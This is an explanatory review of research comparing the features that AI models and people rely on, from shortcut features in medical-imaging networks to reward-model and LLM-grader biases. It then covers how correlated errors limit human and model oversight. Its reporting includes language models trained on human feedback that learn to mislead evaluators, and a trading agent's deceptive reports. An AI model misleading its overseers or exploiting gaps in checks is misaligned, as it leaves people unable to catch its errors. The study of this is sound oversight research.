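Wesp and colleagues found entries for body parts, types of scan and the direction of the image slice, and some that seemed to reflect the patient's age or sex. Of their two models, DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled general images, produced more coherent entries than BiomedParse, which was built for medical images. A model may therefore not need medical training to organise scans by anatomy. The entries were less reliable for patient characteristics. When the researchers used DINOv3's entries to search for abdominal scans of an elderly patient, they got the right body part but not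 reliably the right age.

Those scans excluded diseased patients, but *MEDSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) found entries related to disease in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. An AI model described what the images that activated each entry had in common, then tried to pick out matching images using only the description. For 21 entries, it was right at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions included fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. But MedCLIP had learned from reports in which doctors name these conditions, so its entries do not show that models learn these concepts without labels.

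Four of the 21 descriptions also combined a disease with medical equipment, such as a collapsed lung with tubes in place. Pedersen and colleagues found signs that MedCLIP relies on chest drains to detect a collapsed lung, and an entry that combines the two fits that finding. An entry with a plausible clinical description may therefore contain a shortcut. No doctors checked the descriptions, and the researchers did not test whether switching off individual entries changed a diagnosis.

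### Shortcuts, real signals and undecided cases

Before classifying a feature, researchers need evidence that it changes a model's output, as in the colour-shift experiment. Then they have to find out why the feature predicts the disease.

| Class | Examples | Evidence that would place a feature here |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Hospital of origin, colour balance, surgical ink, chest drains | It comes from how staff treat patients or take images, and it stops helping when that changes |
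| Real signal that doctors did not use | Contact between tumour and fat in bowel cancer | It predicts outcomes beyond what known factors predict, holds across hospitals, and has a plausible cause in the body |
| Undecided | Brown spots near a mole, fine detail outside the marked regions of a mammogram | It changes verdicts, but nobody has separated a cause in the body from other explanations |

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, researchers trained a model to predict bowel cancer survival from tissue slides, then sorted the image patches into groups. The highest-risk group showed tumour cells near fat. This feature predicted survival independently of other factors, which suggests it is a real signal, although the researchers could only speculate about why it was predictive.

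Pathologists later learned to recognise and score this feature themselves. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that other pathologists had separately identified a very similar sign, tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells. This independent discovery makes it much less likely that the feature is an accident of the data. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, found that direct contact predicts a worse outcome. All the studies it combined were retrospective, so differences in treatment could still explain part of the link.

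*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that features found by a model were linked to the spread of bowel cancer even after the researchers accounted for what doctors already measure, and that this also held in patients from a separate dataset.

The undecided cases need different tests. Brown spots on the skin can reflect age or years in the sun, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. Researchers could compare patients of the same age with similar sun exposure. If the spots no longer predicted melanoma, they would be a stand-in for age and sun exposure, which a dermatologist can learn by asking the patient. Darker surrounding skin could reflect the patient's skin tone or poor lighting. Photographing the same people under different lights would help to separate the two. Pinkness can be a shortcut, since an even pink tint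 probably comes from the camera or the light, but doctors have also linked a pink rim around a growth to melanoma. Harmless growths can have a pink rim too.

The most direct test of the fine detail in mammograms would be to image the same women on two machines, much as Witte and colleagues did with tissue on two scanners. That would expose the women to extra radiation, so researchers would probably have to use existing mammograms from many hospitals and machines. If the detail outside the marked regions still predicted cancer when the machine and breast density were the same, the case for a real signal would be much stronger.

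## What do people and language models look for when they judge text and code?

A biopsy can show whether a radiologist or a network was right about a lump. Essays and advice often have no such test, so developers of language models rely on people's opinions. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict these choices, and the developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Any feature that sways these choices can therefore end up in the language model's answers, whether or not it makes them better. Language models increasingly grade other models' answers, so their preferences matter too.

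### What people reward in an answer

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict people's choices in seven collections of comparisons, without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned both answers in each pair into lists of numbers and used a sparse autoencoder to split the difference between the lists into 32 entries. A language model described each entry in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated each entry's effect:

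P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the entry, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ again turns the total into a probability. Including ℓ matters because raters often favour longer answers, and longer answers have more room for lists and headings. The table gives some of the effects with length held constant.

| Collection | Feature of the answer | Change in how often it wins, in percentage points |
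|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where visitors compare chatbots | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM, on contested topics | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

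Raters generally favored direct answers and structured formatting across the collections, but most other preferences depended on who was rating and what they were rating. Raters favored jokes on Reddit and LMArena and disfavored them on HH-RLHF. They also differed on formatting, and an estimated 18% of raters in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists.

Some of these correlations are misleading. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so opposition to sustainability probably doesn't explain why they disfavoured responses that mentioned it. Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

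Some raters had also explained their choices. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the entries that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% for entries chosen at random from the rest. So raters tend to mention real differences between answers, but those differences may not have decided their choice.

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so we can learn little from their results about how much correctness counts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then found the weighted sum of errors that best predicted the ratings, much as in the lens model. Refusing to answer lowered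 the ratings most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the material in the request had much smaller weights.

A second experiment suggests that people often failed to notice factual errors, rather than noticing them and not minding. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write assertively or hesitantly, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68.

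People therefore seem to use tone as a cue when judging whether something is true. However, the instructions that changed the tone also tended to make the hesitant answers shorter, with fewer claims. In addition, the researchers who checked the answers were testing their own hypothesis.

### What model graders reward

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to make them longer, more structured, more flattering, vaguer or more jargon-heavy, and compared how often people, reward models and language models used as graders preferred the altered version. The mismatch between reward models and people was smallest for structure, at about 15%, and was over 50% for vagueness and jargon. Language models used as graders differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose vague answers more often than people did.

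More recent graders also differ from people. *DSArena* (2026) examined 500 comparisons between reports written by data-science agents. People and model graders both favoured features that don't make an analysis correct. People leaned towards reports with more figures and towards agents that finished faster. Model graders were more likely than people to favour analyses in which the agent had made more tool calls (68% of the time, against 61%) or generated more files (72% against 65%).

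The difference was much larger with short stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a model grader preferred the story by a reasoning model, which works through a task before answering, in 59 of 60 pairs. People preferred it 55% of the time, and their tastes varied widely. The grader's engagement scores correlated at −0.70 with sentence length, so short sentences may be part of why the grader preferred those stories.

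*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Model graders and people agreed on about 70% of comparisons overall but only about 30% of those about legal advice, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Graders can reach the same verdicts using different features. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four model graders and found that three favoured longer answers and one, Skywork, did not. Someone who chose a grader only by how often it agreed with people could miss a preference for length until answers became longer without getting better.

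People and models can also disagree when they notice the same things. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and 21 models compared two replies. All the people found the first reply warmer and the second more direct, and so did every model that saw a difference. But four of the seven people preferred the second reply, and 15 of the 21 models preferred the first. The people and models may have weighted warmth and directness differently. This is only one case, the human majority was narrow, and the first reply was cut off in the data, which may have put some people off.

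### Experts and model graders, criterion by criterion

Most of the raters so far were ordinary users or crowdworkers. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, compared two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with three experts in summarisation. The experts had scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

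α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how far the scores for the same summary differ, and D_e is how far they would differ if all the scores were shuffled. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the models' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64. On fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Crowdworkers were about as low as Gemma, at −0.39.

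A negative α can arise because models score consistently lower than experts, not only because they prefer clumsy writing. If experts give every summary a 5 and a model gives every summary a 4, α is close to −1, even though they never disagree about which summary is better. Haldar and colleagues note that their instructions told the models to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. The models may have marked summaries down for missing capitals that the experts ignored.

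The researchers then selected a few dozen sparse-autoencoder entries from inside the models that were more active on summaries the experts had rated either highly or poorly. They trained a simple predictor to estimate the experts' ratings from these entries. Its agreement with the experts on fluency was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. It usually beat the models' own scores on the other criteria too, though not for Gemma on consistency. The models' activations therefore seem to contain more information about quality than their scores do.

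Some of the improvement may have come from the predictor learning how generous the experts were, since it learned from their ratings. The researchers did not report testing whether switching the entries off changed the models' scores, so the entries may not be features that the graders use. Existing descriptions of Gemma's entries mention numbers and code, not the qualities of a summary.

In other fields, model graders agree most with people on clearly defined criteria. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and models rated 24 explanations of why a program failed. The models largely agreed with people on criteria about causes and what to do next. They agreed less on brevity, which people also disagreed about among themselves.

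*BenGER* (2026) found a similar pattern in answers to German legal problems, where agreement was lowest on presentation. The model grader's scores for whether an answer reached the correct result had a correlation with human reviewers' scores of 0.76 for answers written by people but 0.62 for answers written by models. The lower correlation is a problem for oversight because the grader would be most useful for checking text written by models.

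### Ranking research proposals

A well-defined legal problem has a correct result, but nobody knows in advance which research idea will succeed. Some model graders still agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores. The model matched the experts about as well as they matched one another on every quality except soundness. By the square-root rule, a grader that captured everything the experts had in common would reach a correlation of at least 0.75. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that a model grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% among the experts themselves, but this comparison used only ten pairs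 of reports.

Models did much worse on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which asks which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were within the range expected from guessing.

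To find out why, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel or easier to complete. They compared these answers with the models' predictions and with the researchers' preferences.

| Feature, as scored by the models | Correlation with the models' predictions | Correlation with the researchers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| More important | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
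| More novel | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |
| Easier to complete | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |

The models could apparently identify which proposals were novel in the way researchers liked, but this barely affected their predictions. The predictions depended instead on the models' assessments of importance, which had little to do with the researchers' preferences.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. The researchers tested this more directly, by removing the question and running the models again. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, the accuracy of five leading models rose by an average of 17 percentage points. On the other pairs, it did not change on average.

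These results show how models differ from this group of researchers, not who has better judgement. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models got little time to think and no web search. The choice of proposals may also help explain why GPT-6 Astra did so well in *InsightPro*. The ideas in *InsightPro* came from six different systems, which probably made good and bad ones easier to tell apart, whereas one system wrote and filtered all the proposals in *TASTE*.

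### Which words matter in a coding task?

Running a model's code shows whether it works, but not which parts of the instructions the model used to write it. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two experienced programmers mark the important words in 1,138 descriptions of short Python tasks. The programmers marked about seven of the 30 words in a typical description, most often words that specify a property, such as "all" or "first". After settling on four kinds of keyword, they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.7.

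The researchers then ranked the words by their importance to six models, using 12 methods. One method was to replace each word with a plausible alternative and measure how much the model's code changed. With this method, every model's agreement with the programmers was below an α of 0.3. For the ten most important words, agreement was 0.17 for GPT-4, which solved 67% of the tasks, and 0.28 for CodeParrot, which solved less than 4%.

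GPT-4 may score low because it can still work out the task from the other words when one is replaced. Scores also depend on the method. With SHAP, which deletes words instead of replacing them, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and CodeParrot 0.17. But CodeParrot, the weakest of the six models at programming, scored 0.48 with attention weights from its last layer, the closest match to humans in the study.

Kou and colleagues also examined 211 incorrect programs and judged that patterns in the models' attention could explain 27% of the errors. Every model in the study except GPT-4 solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so these results are a poor guide to the models that programmers use now. The keywords that programmers marked show what they consider important, which may differ from what they use when they write code.

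### Features that people and agents build

In data science, people and AI agents also choose which features a model will use. They might calculate a new column from a patient's records to help a model predict whether the patient will return to hospital. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared such choices in a ten-day competition with 17 prediction problems from fields such as healthcare, insurance and banking. They later ran AI agents on the same problems without human help. The best agent would have placed ninth among the 29 teams. It scored 0.51 on a scale based on rank, and the best team scored 0.86.

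Successful teams often built features from knowledge that was not in the data. On the healthcare problems, some compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and calculated how stable the signs were over time. In banking, some added rules based on credit-risk thresholds. The agents mostly applied standard methods to the main table and made poor use of the accompanying images and documents.

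The competition does not show that people working alone would beat agents, because the teams could use any AI tools. They also had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem, while each agent had ten minutes. The data were synthetic, and the organisers had hidden useful information in images and text so that standard methods would do badly. It is also hard to say how much the teams' special features contributed, since the evidence comes mainly from their code and reports.

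According to those reports, agents often proposed complicated sets of features that lowered the predictive model's score on validation data, so some competitors formed their own hypotheses first and used the agents only to write code.

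## When does a difference in features stop an overseer from catching errors?

In the data-science competition, people could reject an agent's features without knowing why the agent had proposed them, because they could compare the predictive model's validation scores with and without those features. A radiologist who disagrees with a network about a faint lump has no such test to run while the patient waits. Whether a feature divergence stops an overseer from catching errors depends on four conditions:

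- Can the overseer check the output without knowing how the model reached it?
- Do the overseer's cues carry information in the cases where the model fails?
- Did the developers train the model to satisfy those cues?
- Does the model's use differ from the conditions in which people tested it?

Each condition matters because it affects how often the model and the overseer are wrong about the same case.

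### How often both are wrong

Let a be the share of cases the model gets wrong, and b the share the overseer would get wrong without help. If each judge scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the model's average score is a and the overseer's is b. The product of their scores on a case is 1 only if both are wrong, so the average product is P, the chance that both are wrong.

A correlation is the average product minus the product of the averages, divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability a and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)), so the error correlation is

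φ = (P − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Rearranging gives

P = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The term ab is how often both judges would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the rest is the extra overlap. (When the judges are equally accurate, φ is the same as the κ used to measure error consistency.)

Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of cases and the overseer on 30%. Then ab is 0.06 and the square-root term is about 0.183. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

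| | Independent errors (φ = 0) | Overlapping errors (φ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 633 |
| Model wrong, overseer right | 140 | 67 |
| Model right, overseer wrong | 240 | 167 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 133 |

The model is right 80% of the time and the overseer 70% of the time in both columns, so a hospital that measured only accuracy could not tell the two situations apart. The overseer misses 30% of the model's 200 errors if the errors are independent, but about 67% if φ is 0.4. Disagreement is also a weaker sign that the model is wrong when φ is 0.4, because the model is wrong in 29% of disagreements, compared with 37% when errors are independent.

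At these error rates, φ can range from about −0.33, where the overseer catches every model error, to 0.76, where the overseer catches none. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of models. In its example, two judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, but on 5% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

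The formula treats all wrong answers alike. If a question has many possible answers, the overseer and the model may give different wrong answers, and the overseer may still notice that they disagree. The formula also assumes the overseer reaches a judgement before seeing the model's output, and seeing it can change both b and φ.

Features do not appear in the formula. In both invented hospitals, the radiologist and the model used the same features, yet φ was −0.25 at one and 1 at the other. A difference in features helps or harms oversight only by changing the two error rates or the correlation between the errors.

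### Checking the answer itself

Suppose a model gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, whether the model calculated the factors or had memorised them. The chance that the model and the overseer are both wrong, P, can never be larger than the chance that the overseer is wrong, b. So when the overseer's check is nearly perfect, P is close to zero however different their methods are.

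Overseers can check most outputs only partially. In a pilot for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judging whether programs were correct wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. Each problem came with about 34 tests, written by people who had no time limit. A program can pass a few simple tests and still fail on very large numbers, so a good check does not help an overseer who lacks the time to run it.

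An overseer can sometimes catch an error without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking whether 61 is smaller than 72, and then whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. The researchers used such pairs to look for errors that two models share. Across their datasets, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes.

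In the remaining cases, at least one of the models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were wrong but consistent. This check catches few errors in a model that rarely contradicts itself, even if the model is often wrong. An overseer who cannot test such a model's answers directly has to rely on cues.

### Cues that work where the model fails

A chest X-ray model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it will miss untreated patients. A doctor who looks at the lung itself can catch those errors because the doctor and the model use different features. But a radiologist who judges lumps by their spiky edges cannot catch a model's error on a faint, smooth lump. An overseer's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong therefore matters more than their overall accuracy.

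*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compares 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Both the physicians and the models could list several possible diagnoses. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model missed.

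Physicians listed the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases where the models failed, compared with 51% of all cases. Some cases were probably hard for everyone. The physicians' knowledge was still useful, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. When Zöller and colleagues combined the lists with a formula, mixed groups of physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

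The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, and stronger models may fail for different reasons. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models by cause. Lack of knowledge accounted for 19% and 32% of errors in two weaker models, but at most about 4% in three stronger ones. The stronger models' errors mostly came from ignoring or misreading an important clue. A doctor might catch such an error because the clue is in the case notes, but might also overlook it.

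### Models trained to satisfy the overseer

Training can make an overseer's cues less useful even when it improves the model. In the example with independent errors, the overseer notices 140 of the model's 200 errors. Suppose the developers train the model on the overseer's corrections, and this removes exactly those 140 errors. The model's error rate falls from 20% to 6%, but the overseer misses every error that remains. Worse, training could leave the 140 errors in place but hide them from the overseer, who would then approve all 200.

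Wen and colleagues reported a result of this second kind. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, the reward came from reward models trained on people's ratings. For the programs, it came from passing the two simplest tests, which approximated how people had checked code in the pilot. People then judged outputs from before and after training, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

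People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after training, although correctness hardly changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. More assertive answers could be one reason. Hosking and colleagues found that people overlook more factual errors in assertive answers, and found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive.

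*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examines the original experiment's code and casts doubt on how much the experiment shows. It reports that the reward models for the story task never saw the stories, so they could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether it was true. The model being trained saw extracts so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them.

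Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the story task with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (guessing would give 50%). When they returned to the short extracts with the newer model, accuracy stayed low but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result.

They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two set-ups, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The original researchers defended the limited information given to judges as realistic, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. The two sets of results are compatible if a model learns whatever its reward depends on, whether that is being right or only being convincing. In that case, an overseer's cues are most likely to mislead where the people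 or models that supply the reward cannot check the answer.

### When use differs from testing

The melanoma network raised false alarms on 16% of benign moles when the skin was unmarked. A clinic whose surgeons photograph moles before marking them can rely on that figure without knowing that the network responds to ink. If the surgeons start marking the moles first, the rate could rise to 54%. A dermatologist could predict this from knowing about the ink, but not from the results on unmarked skin alone.

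The overlap between two judges' errors can change in the same way. A clinic might find that its doctors catch most of a model's errors in one group of patients, and then use the model with patients whose disease looks different to both the doctors and the model. The error correlation measured in the first group would no longer apply.

Tools for detecting shared errors can also perform worse on new data. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to use two models' internal activity to identify false claims that both had accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of data it had trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

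### How much people could add

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often people and models make different mistakes on tasks related to oversight. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Some were about whether an AI assistant had deceived someone or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others tested facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. The researchers recruited 416 raters online and used the most common answer among three of them for each item. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

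| | Share of items |
|---|---|
| People and Sonnet both right | 49.8% |
| People right, Sonnet wrong | 12.7% |
| People wrong, Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and people on 62.5%. An ideal selector, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would reach 78.0%. That large gain is possible because people were right on about 37% of the items Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5% of those items.

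A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was a less useful partner for Sonnet than people were. Gemini and the human raters were almost equally accurate on the held-out test items, at 64.9% and 64.6%. But errors correlated more strongly between the two models (0.60) than in human-model pairs (0.41). The reported accuracies imply that Gemini was wrong on about 76% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 63% for people.

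The size of the possible gain depends partly on how Shi and colleagues chose the tasks. They left out datasets on which a model scored 70% or more in a first screening, because people would have little to correct in a nearly perfect model. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3 Flash is among the strongest models now available, so people might find fewer errors to correct in newer ones.

### When people see the model's suggestions

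The raters in these comparisons worked without help, whereas an overseer usually sees the model's output. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

With Sonnet's suggestions, people's accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With Gemini's smaller questions, accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People became more accurate on the items the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 64.5% with Gemini's questions.

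This resembles the worked example, in which accuracy stays the same while the overseer catches fewer errors. Applying the formula to the study's figures for Sonnet gives a correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's of about 0.39 without assistance and 0.62 with it. People who saw Sonnet's suggestions shared its errors about as much as Gemini did.

Sonnet's suggestions often included the right answer. On the items about deception where Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They could not see Sonnet's order of preference, so they were not simply following a ranking. The reasons given with the suggestions may have persuaded them.

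The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show whether they assigned people to the conditions at random. For the robot tasks, the unassisted group had only 11 raters, and the group that answered Gemini's smaller questions had 43. Differences between the groups could therefore explain part of the change. But weaker raters would probably have done worse on all items, and the assisted raters did better on the items the model got right.

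An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), found a less damaging effect. People saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, but only on items where the model was least confident. Their accuracy on these items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. In this study, assistance did not reduce people's ability to correct the model, but it did little to improve that ability.

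Almost all the raters in both studies were members of the public, and experts might resist wrong suggestions better. Some evidence suggests that experts also fail to make full use of a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model evidently ignored or overruled much of what it got right, but these scores do not show whether they caught its errors.

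### Choosing whom to believe

Another approach is to collect the human and model answers separately and choose between them. A selector that starts with the model's answers and sometimes switches to the human ones changes accuracy by

gain = share of model errors corrected − share of right model answers overruled

In the October study, switching from the model's answer to the human answer every time they disagreed would correct 12.7% of items but spoil 15.5%, lowering accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The selector therefore has to recognise the disagreements in which people are right.

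Shi and colleagues tested routing rules based on the confidence of the model, the people or both, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source, though it improved in some combinations.

One reason is that confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among the human raters did so with an AUC of only 0.64. Sonnet could also be consistently wrong. One rule chose whichever source, Sonnet or the human raters, gave more consistent answers, and kept Sonnet's answer in a tie. On the unsafe robot tasks, this rule rejected 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer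 all five times.

The May study also found little benefit. Its 1,886 items covered specialist knowledge, long texts, facts and deception. On the test items used for routing, GPT-5 mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. The best routing rule raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

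If the 8.9% refers to the same items as the accuracy figures, the formula gives an error correlation of about 0.29, lower than in the October study. People's errors overlapped less with the model's, but people made so many more errors that they could offer fewer corrections. Low error correlation is therefore not enough to make someone a good overseer.

Xu and colleagues found that, when judging possible deception, people tended to notice social manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. Shi and colleagues turned these and other patterns from the May study into instructions for a language model, which decided whether a person or a model should answer each new question.

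The instructions did not carry over to the new tasks. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with the model alone, though with only eight datasets the difference could be due to chance. Even knowing where people outperform models may not help when the tasks change.

Developers could instead try to make a model's errors less like people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this in forecasting tasks by prompting a model to correct likely human errors, argue against people's reasoning or rely on different information. Several prompts changed the correlation between the model's errors and people's, but it went from positive to negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

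### Checking one model with another

Developers can also use a second model, instead of a person, to check the first, but this works only if the second model fails on different cases. The correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini fits a wider pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random.

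Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it inflated the scores of less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models by rejecting correct answers that differed from its own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure of similarity accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Model graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

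Adding more graders helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Someone who trusted unanimous verdicts would have missed all 51.

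Choosing models from different families (Llama and Qwen, for example) may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to judge from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that the classifiers accepted for both models in a pair was almost the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

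Even if φ falls, the ab term in the formula remains, and it accounted for about half of the shared errors. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than a more different one, depending on how accurate and independent each is.

### Do different errors mean different features?

Goel and colleagues use shared mistakes as a sign of shared internal mechanisms, following the reasoning of Geirhos and colleagues. But the robot tasks show why we can't conclude that people and Sonnet use different features just because they make different mistakes.

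In tasks that named specific objects and actions, Shi and colleagues found that people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted. People were therefore more cautious in 63 of the 66 disagreements. We would expect this if people and Sonnet noticed the same dangers but people needed less evidence before refusing.

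The pattern reversed in a set of reports by an AI trading agent that had received inside information. Sonnet was more willing than people to call the reports deceptive. It wrongly accused the agent in 31 cases that people judged correctly, and caught four deceptive reports that people missed. People wrongly accused the agent in two cases that Sonnet got right. Again, Sonnet and people may have judged the same evidence by different standards.

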